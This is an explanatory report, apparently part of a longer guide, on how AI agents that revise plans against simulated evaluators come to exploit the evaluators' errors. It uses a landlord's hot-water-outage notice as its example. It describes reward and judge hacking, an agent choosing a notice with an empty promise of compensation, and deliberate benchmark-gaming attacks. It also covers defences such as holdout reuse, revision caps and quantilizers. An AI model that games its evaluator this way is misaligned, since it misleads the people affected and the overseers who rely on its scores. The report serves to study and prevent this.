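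The same study compared kinds of feedback. The optimizer's prompts gained 0.075 on new topics when it received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, but lost 0.021 when it received only one overall score, with each figure averaged over two runs. The detailed comments helped the optimizer find changes that generalized.

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 to choose prompts by comparing their outputs in pairs, then scored the outputs against reference answers. On a five-point scale, Llama rated their method's prompts 0.18 points above a rival method's. Four judges from Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic also rated them higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. The rival method had also used a language-model judge, so any inflation common to both methods would not show up in the difference. Every judge also had reference answers to score against,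 which a judge of a new hot-water notice would not have.

How well gains transfer between evaluators can depend on which one guided the search. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. They used feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3), then scored the results with both. The table gives the gain over the original prompt on a 100-point scale.

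| Model answering | Tuned with strict, scored by strict | Tuned with lenient, scored by strict | Tuned with lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned with strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

For three of the four models, tuning with the lenient judge gave the best results under the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues attributed this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions and rules about particular cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to leave out of an answer on defamation. The lenient judge's feedback led to a general outline that suited many questions. A manager might therefore let the agent revise with a lenient simulator and keep a strict one for the final check. But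 the study had only one judge of each kind, so something other than leniency could explain the difference.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that a prompt tuned with a judge from one model family becomes partly fitted to how that family interprets the instructions. It recommends tuning with a judge from another family and validating with a third company's model.

A gain that carries over to a new judge is stronger evidence the more independent that judge is. Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant kept a large gain with an unfamiliar simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only half of the time. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which errors that a model learned in training also transferred across judge families. Such transfer would limit even the strict reference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),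 which requires models from three leading companies to agree.

### Reusing a held-out set

Finding a new evaluator for every revision would take a lot of work. Statisticians face the same problem with test data, and they have found ways to reuse one test set many times by limiting how much each result reveals about it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst works freely with a training set but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm, which compares the average result on the two sets. The analyst learns only that the averages are close if they are, and otherwise gets an estimate with random noise added.

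Suppose the property manager has two random groups of tenants, and the agent revises its notice using group A. If 80% of group A and 78% of group B would accept a draft, the agent learns only that the figures agree. If a later draft gets 92% in group A and 79% in group B, the agent learns that there is a gap and gets a blurred figure for group B, perhaps 81%. It never learns group B's reactions precisely enough to tailor the notice to that group's peculiarities. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the agent can safely ask can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set (here, group B), as long as the number of gaps is at most about the square of that size.

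Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and adjust their entries to the public scores. The Ladder publishes a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

With a margin of 5 points, successive notices scoring 60%, 62%, 66%, 69% and 71% would get published scores of 60%, 60%, 65%, 65% and 70%. An agent can't tell from the published scores whether changing one word gained half a point, so it can't accumulate many small gains that come from luck. The published score can rise at most eight times between 60% and 100%, which limits how much information about the test set can leak.

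For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is of the order of

(log(k)/n)^(1/3).

Keeping the same guarantee for a thousand submissions instead of ten takes only about three times as many test items. Publishing every score exactly is far riskier, because it lets an attacker make the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

The Ladder's protection depends on having only one ranking. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider tests with several criteria that users can weight themselves. An entry that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions reveal something new. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set still grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria is around log k, the test set has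 to grow with √k. Going from ten submissions to a thousand then takes ten times as many test items, rather than three times as many.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending questions to one of two models, and the attacker used the feedback to combine the rules into a final entry. When the benchmark revealed only new overall records, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. The figure was 95% when the benchmark revealed the scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

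This seems to conflict with Lumer and colleagues' finding that detailed feedback produced better prompts, but a manager can use both results. The simulator that guides the revisions can give full objections from the nurse, the parents and the older tenants, while the held-out evaluator should give as little feedback as possible, ideally one yes or no at the end.

None of these guarantees covers bias in the simulator. They all assume that the held-out items are independent random draws from the population of interest, and they protect against mistaking a chance pattern in one sample for a real one. If groups A and B both consist of simulated tenants, Thresholdout can limit the sampling error in the agent's figure but not the simulator's systematic error.

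Filling the held-out set with real tenants' past reactions wouldn't solve this by itself. The same labelled photographs can be used to test any new image classifier, because the right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier. But a tenant's reaction to last winter's notice depends on that notice, so someone has to show tenants the new one to learn how they would react to it.

### Asking a few tenants

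Real people supply the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's argument calls for. They also seem to share fewer mistakes with one another than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5, although the estimate treats the people who gave the labels as interchangeable.

A small trial can reveal a large error in the simulator's prediction. Suppose the agent has chosen the notice with the empty promise, and the simulator predicts that 95% of tenants will accept it when only 40% would. If the manager shows it to ten randomly chosen tenants, there is only about a 1% chance that eight or more will accept it, so the trial will almost certainly cast doubt on the prediction.

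A sample of ten tenants is too small to measure a modest overstatement of approval. If 66% of all tenants would accept a notice, the share who accept in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 points, much larger than the 6-point gap between predicted and actual approval. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would require asking about 110 of the building's 200 tenants, which is nearly the same as sending the notice.

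The trial has other drawbacks. It uses up some of the warning time, and the tenants who take part will tell their neighbours about the outage. They may also be politer when a manager asks for their opinion than they would be on the second cold morning. Showing the notice to people outside the building would keep the news from spreading, but they may react differently because they don't have to live there. If the agent revises the notice after the trial, those ten tenants are no longer held out, so the next version needs ten others.

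A manager might use people's reactions to tune an automatic evaluator instead of asking them about every notice, but the evaluator can overfit too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge of software projects matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

A method from Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, uses simulated people to get more out of a few real ones. It builds on an existing technique, prediction-powered inference. The manager asks some tenants and has the simulator predict the reply of every tenant, including those who were asked. The estimate of overall approval is

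λ × (average prediction for the tenants not asked) + average of (reply − λ × prediction) for the tenants asked.

Suppose λ = 1 and the manager asks 20 tenants. The simulator predicts that 74% will accept, and 65% do, so its prediction was 9 points too high. It predicts 72% for the other 180 tenants, so the estimate is 72% minus 9 points, or 63%. This corrects the average error even if every language model would make the same error, because the correction comes from the tenants' own replies.

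The method sets λ according to how well the predictions track the replies. If the predictions are useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate becomes the average of the 20 replies. Good predictions let the manager ask fewer people. By the paper's variance formula, if the manager asks one person in six, a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and replies reduces the number of people needed by 30%.

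That is also about the largest saving Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues found. They used three Mistral models to predict people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books, and extended the technique to correct errors that aren't a simple shift or rescaling. The ratings came from existing collections rather than a live trial. The statistical guarantee is for large samples, and the confidence intervals were too narrow for some books and songs with unusual ratings. With only 20 tenants, the manager should treat the 63% as a rough figure.

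If the simulator can only predict which of two notices will do better, the manager can use a test that requires less evidence to confirm that prediction and more to contradict it, while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%. When the prediction is wrong, a moderate version keeps at least half of the standard test's chance of detecting a real difference. In the experiments, it needed fewer people than the standard test on films, where the predictions were good, but could do worse on jokes, where they were noisy.

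The correction applies only if the 20 tenants see the notice the agent chose, because a correction based on ordinary drafts would miss the errors that the search selected for. To measure informed approval, the manager would also have to tell the tenants about the contractor's one-day offer before asking whether they approve.

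## Limiting how hard the agent searches

A revision cap sets in advance the maximum number of drafts an agent may submit to its simulator. It needs no second evaluator and no data about tenants. A lower cap gives the agent fewer chances to exploit the simulator's errors, but also fewer chances to find a good notice.

### Choosing a revision cap

A cap on the number of drafts limits the agent that writes fresh drafts until one passes. As before, tenants would accept 10% of its drafts, and the simulator approves 90% of the good drafts and 10% of the bad ones, or 18% of all drafts. The chance that at least one draft passes is 45% (1 − 0.82³) with a cap of 3 and 98% with a cap of 20. If no good draft exists, raising the cap from 3 to 20 increases the chance of an approval from 27% to 88%, and every approval is wrong.

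In ordinary cases, half of the approved notices are good, so the higher cap raises the chance of sending a good notice from 22% to 49% and the chance of sending a bad one by the same amount. Whether the higher cap is worthwhile depends on how common hopeless cases are and how much harm a wrong approval does.

Count the benefit of a good notice as 1, the harm of a bad one as c, and the result of handing the decision to the manager as 0. If a fraction h of cases are hopeless, then after r rejections another draft is worth submitting as long as

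(1 − h) × 0.82^r × 0.09 × (1 − c) > h × 0.9^r × 0.1 × c.

The left side is the expected gain from ordinary cases, where the next draft is as likely to be approved rightly as wrongly. The right side is the expected harm from hopeless cases, where no good draft exists. As r grows, the left side shrinks faster than the right, because long runs of rejections are more common in hopeless cases. The table gives the best cap for several values.

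| Harm of a bad notice, relative to the benefit of a good one | 5% of cases hopeless | 20% hopeless | 50% hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 43 | 26 | 11 |
| One half | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 19 | 2 | 0 |

A cap of 0 means the agent should go straight to the manager. This is the best cap whenever a bad notice does at least as much harm as a good one does good, because at least half of the approved notices are bad. The exact cap matters less when the harm is moderate. With 20% hopeless cases and a harm of one half, the best cap is 14, but any cap from 10 to 20 achieves at least 97% of the best cap's expected value.

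These caps apply to independent drafts. Experiments with rounds of revision are a better guide for an agent that edits one notice to address simulated objections.

### How many rounds of revision help

In several such experiments, the gains level off within one to three rounds. In *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote replies to simulated people seeking mental health support. A second model judged each reply against a clinical rating scale for counselling and either allowed it or asked for a revision. The share of conversations that met a quality threshold was 69.0% with no revision, then 77.3%, 83.9%, 86.7% and 87.8% after one to four rounds. The researchers recommend a single revision, although the second round added 6.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the first.

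Those percentages are closer to predicted approval than to actual approval, because they come from the same kind of judge that guided the revisions. Sixty mental health professionals also rated replies before and after revision, and they scored the revised ones significantly higher on six of seven scales. But a clinician on the research team compared 48 replies with their revisions and judged 30 to be better, 8 about the same and 10 worse. Some revisions replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which left the person less room to talk about their own reasons for change. The rating scale discourages excessive questioning, so the writer may have met that criterion while making the conversation worse.

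In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B revised answers that had to meet requirements such as a set length or format. Quality stopped improving after about three rounds while processing time kept growing, so Park set the limit at three. Rewriting the whole answer often broke requirements that the previous version had met, so Park's system changes only the faulty parts. A manager's agent could likewise add the missing hours to its notice and leave the rest alone.

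An agent can also stop when a new draft fails to beat the old one. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites an answer, compares the two versions, and stops when it doesn't choose the new one or after ten rounds. The loop ran for 3.4 rounds on average. GPT-4 preferred the result to the best of ten separate answers 98% of the time, though this measures only another model's preference. If the judge overrates every new draft, the loop will run for all ten rounds.

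None of these experiments measured whether the people affected by a plan accepted it, so although three rounds is a sensible starting point for the hot-water notice, it could be too many or too few.

### Overoptimization and drift

Quality can also fall when no score guides the revisions. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers from data on 28 fields in Japan. In each of ten further rounds, the model wrote code for new analyses, received the results and rewrote the advice. Twelve crop scientists and fourteen language models then read all eleven versions in random order and scored each from 1 to 7 on seven criteria.

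| Average score | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The first few revisions made the advice more useful, for example by changing "maintain shallow flooding" to a water depth of 3 to 5 centimetres. Later versions were longer and more abstract, and by the last round the agent had produced 93 figures. Scores for attention to costs kept rising, although the data contained no economic information, so the agent had to invent its economic reasoning.

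This decline resembles overoptimization but is better described as drift, in which repeated rewriting lowers quality and evaluators of every kind can detect it. In overoptimization, the score that guides the search does not reflect the decline. Here the agent never saw a score, and the language-model judges also detected the decline.

The two problems need different remedies. If the notice is drifting, the agent can have its simulator score every version and send the best one. In the farming study, the language models scored each criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points too high, but they ranked the rounds similarly to the scientists (a correlation of 0.76 for the overall score). If the agent has been revising to raise the simulator's score, the simulator's ranking may be wrong, so the agent needs a cap on the search or an evaluator that the search has not used.

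The choice of judge matters even for detecting drift. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the round each model rated highest with the round the scientists rated highest, on the seven criteria and the overall average. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the scientists on seven of these eight measures. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. The study followed one chain of revisions on one topic, so the peak at round 3 could easily fall elsewhere in another case.

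Drift can begin with the first revision. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and five language models to answer a question, then showed them their answer and let them revise it without any new information. In one task, they guessed a reviewer's rating of a film from 1 to 10. Every model's average squared error rose, by 5% to 29%, while the average person's fell by 18%. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models' accuracy hardly changed. The main models date from 2025 or earlier, but two from the GPT-5 series followed the same pattern.

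Tao and colleagues conclude that a model revising without outside information is mostly generating another answer. Simulated objections also come from a language model, so they add no outside information, though they can remind the agent of a fact it already has but left out. Calling the contractor to ask whether the work could start after the morning showers would give the agent new information for the next draft.

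### Selecting less sharply

A cap limits how many drafts the agent compares. Another approach is to let it compare many drafts without always taking the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing draft i, with score S_i, with probability

exp(λS_i) / Σ_j exp(λS_j).

When λ is zero, every draft is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-K selection. If λ is 0.1 and scores are in percentage points, a draft that leads another by 10 points is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

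The simulator badly overrates the empty promise of compensation. If one of 64 drafts contains the promise, best-of-K selection sends that draft almost every time, while soft selection with λ = 0.1 sends it about 29% of the time. But when none of the drafts contains the promise, soft selection lowers actual approval from 68% to about 62%, because it often passes over notices that really are better.

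Since one draft in 200 contains the promise, these effects happen to cancel, and actual approval averages about 61% with either method. But soft selection cuts the overall chance of sending the promise from 27% to about 9%. At least in this example, capping the search at 16 drafts and taking the best is both simpler and more effective than soft selection, with an 8% chance of sending the promise and average approval of 64%.

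In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a way to choose how strongly to select for high scores. They replace each score with u, its percentile among ordinary drafts, expressed from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n selection, the chosen draft's percentile has density nu^(n−1). They prove that, as n grows, the true quality of the selected draft either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also covers cases in which quality only rises.

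Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of drafts with both simulator scores and true quality to find the turning point. For soft selection, it looks for the λ at which

Cov(true quality, u) = 0

among the drafts that would be selected. In other words, the agent should select more sharply only while a higher score still goes with better quality among the drafts it is likely to send.

For a simple case with best-of-n selection, suppose that a notice's true value equals its percentile, except that the top tenth of notices are worthless. The expected value of the chosen notice is

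n/(n + 1) × 0.9^(n+1).

This is 0.41 for a single draft and peaks at 0.49 with three. With ten drafts it falls to 0.29, so the agent would have done better to send its first draft.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and takes the best of that many drafts. With μ = 4 the agent writes five drafts on average. The selected percentile has density

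(μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson lets developers adjust μ continuously, whereas n has to be a whole number. It also comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near ordinary drafts. But the score is the simulator's, so Best-of-Poisson will still lead to worse notices if μ is too high.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a reward model wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft selection with a well-chosen λ then gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. In a second test, with trained reward models, soft selection reached the peak of true reward without the later fall. Calibration would be the hard part for a manager, who would need real tenants' opinions of many notices, including the unusual ones that score highest. The researchers used another reward model to supply the true quality of 12,600 responses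 to each prompt.

### Modest gains in robot models

Soft selection has also helped a little in robotics, where the outcome of each choice is easier to check. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model that controls a robot arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, then measured how often the arm finished its task without breaking a safety rule. It succeeded 43.8% of the time when it used the first proposal.

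| Error in the simulator | Best of 75 | Soft selection, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers tried four settings and judged them on the same tasks, so the optimizer's curse has probably inflated the best results slightly. Each type of error also had a different best setting, which a user would not know in advance.

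Some of the gain from soft selection may be unrelated to simulator errors. Taking the best of 75 with an accurate simulator achieved 49.8%, less than soft selection achieved with two of the inaccurate ones. The simulator predicted only five control steps ahead, so even an accurate score was an imperfect guide to finishing the task, and soft selection may have compensated for that.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

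An agent can use pessimism instead of selecting less sharply. This means lowering scores more when it has less reason to trust them. In the earlier example, a rent credit scored 70% and a less predictable lottery for hotel rooms scored 72%. The standard deviation of the simulator's error is 5 points for the rent credit and 10 for the lottery. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score leaves 65% and 62%, so the agent chooses the rent credit.

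Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate this uncertainty automatically. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network does this poorly for unfamiliar responses, so they use its error α as a penalty, which they call caution:

adjusted score = reward − λα.

They tested it by choosing among 512 answers that a small Llama model gave to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

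| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Caution clearly reduced the damage from a long search. But picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward did almost as well on GSM8K as combining typicality with the reward, and it did better on the other two sets. The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The experiment therefore shows that typical answers are often right when the reward model is poor, but it is weaker evidence that caution can preserve the useful part of a good score.

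Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method as too conservative because it keeps every selection close to ordinary responses, even when an unusual one would be better. Caution has a milder version of this problem. If no manager in the simulator's training data ever lent tenants electric kettles, the penalty would count against lending them, however useful it was.

A familiar plan can also be wrong. A cautious agent would not flag "A brief interruption to the hot water service", because the phrase is ordinary. Distance from the training data similarly failed to identify the bad plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

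### Quantilizers

The soft method and caution reduce the influence of errors but don't limit how bad the result can be. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers to provide such a limit, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the notices an agent ordinarily writes. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it sends a random notice from the top 10%.

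Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property behind the limit. If D(a) is the probability of an action in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So its notices cause, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm that the score does not measure as ordinary notices do. This bound holds even if nobody knows which notices are harmful. Taylor also proves that no strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected score.

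For the empty promise, which appears in 0.5% of drafts and always scores near the top, the results are as follows.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of sending the promise | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 5% | 65% |
| 1% | 50% | 55% |

With q at 10%, the chance of sending the promise stays at about 5% no matter how many drafts the agent writes. Under best-of-K selection, the chance reaches 72% with 256 drafts.

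A revision cap provides a similar limit. If the agent picks the best of K independent drafts, any given kind of notice is at most K times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draft, because at least one of the K drafts must be of that kind. A cap of 10 therefore gives the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and in this example the two perform similarly, with actual approval of 64% and 65%. The bound no longer holds when the agent edits its drafts in response to the simulator, because ten rounds of editing can produce a notice that the agent would never have written as a first draft.

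The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution, and small risks build up over repeated decisions. An agent that sends 20 notices with q = 0.1 has a 64% chance of making the empty promise at least once, compared with 10% if it sends ordinary drafts. Carey shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action. Without that limit, imitating the base distribution is safer.

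Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control and video-game tasks with a misleading score. Quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the score, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one task, where a simulated robot had to hop forward. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

### Rules for the loop

A manager can also set rules for what happens before and after the agent reaches its cap. Researchers have tested parts of some of these rules, but not on real people's reactions to a plan.

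| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fix the criterion before drafting | Partly tested: specific criteria find more faults than general ones |
| Record rejected drafts | Recommended, but its effect on decisions is untested |
| Use the simulator to find objections | Partly tested: specific feedback can improve a text |
| Ask a person at the cap | Recommended, but untested as a stopping rule |

The criterion should be fixed in advance, because an agent that can change it can also search for one that a bad plan meets. If a bad notice has an independent 10% chance of meeting each of three criteria, it has a 27% chance of meeting at least one. The criterion should also be specific. In the counselling study by Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, a judge using general criteria of safety, helpfulness and empathy flagged 0.4% of replies for revision, while the judge using the clinical scale flagged 33%. The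 study did not test whether fixing the criterion in advance made any difference.

The manager can use a record of rejected drafts to see how much the agent searched before a draft was approved, and so how far to trust the approval. The record should count drafts from restarts and helper agents, because seven agents with three drafts each can submit 21 in total. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend keeping the code, figures and text from every round so that experts can trace mistakes, and they published their own.

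The simulator is more useful for finding objections than for approving a plan, because the agent can check an objection against the notice but can't check a prediction of 90% approval that way. The professionals' ratings in the counselling study suggest that revising in response to specific objections can help, though the ten replies that got worse are a reason to check each edit.

The agent can learn much less from the absence of simulated objections than from an objection. Khattar and colleagues tried discarding every action that their inaccurate simulator predicted would be unsafe. The robot still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. An agent that revises its plan until its simulated tenants have no complaints would have the same problem, because it would be treating a lack of complaints as approval. It should collect objections to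 one or two drafts, deal with the real ones, and then stop revising.

When the agent reaches its cap, it should give the decision to the manager along with its best drafts, the objections it could not answer and any facts the notice leaves out, such as the contractor's one-day offer. A low cap can mean a lot of work for the manager. If 20% of cases are hopeless, a cap of 3 drafts sends 59% of cases to the manager, and a quarter of those are hopeless. A cap of 14 sends only 10%, and about half of those are hopeless. The earlier table of caps leaves out the manager's time, so a busy manager should allow somewhat more drafts.

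Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour. Experts would score one small pilot, and developers would keep only the language-model judges that matched the experts' choice of best round. Developers would then use those judges to decide when to stop later runs, and an expert would check only the final version. The researchers describe this as practical guidance, based on a single case, that still needs validation.

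### What a cap throws away

A cap on the number of drafts discards real improvements. With a cap of 3 instead of 20, an agent that waits for an approval sends a good notice 22% of the time instead of 49%. For an agent that picks the highest-scoring draft, actual approval falls from 67% to 63% if the simulator has no rare blind spots. Such a low cap is a mistake when a bad notice does little harm or is easy to correct, as with a reminder about recycling.

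For the hot-water notice, the loss is smaller than it seems, because the extra drafts would have produced as many bad notices as good ones. When the agent stops without an approval, the manager can also still find the improvement, perhaps by negotiating with the contractor, which the agent may not have the authority to do.

The agent can also write better drafts. If half of its drafts were good instead of a tenth, a cap of 3 would lead to a good notice 79% of the time and a bad one 9%. That is far better than twenty attempts at the original quality, which produce good and bad notices equally often. To do this, the agent could check the repair schedule and the tenants' needs before it starts, and submit three different plans (gym showers, a rent credit, a one-day repair) instead of three wordings of the same plan.

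The manager can adjust the cap between outages, using a record of how tenants responded to each notice and how many drafts came before it. If notices from later drafts turn out as well as those from early ones, the manager can raise the cap. The agent should not be able to raise it during a search, because a run of rejections may be the best sign that no good notice exists.
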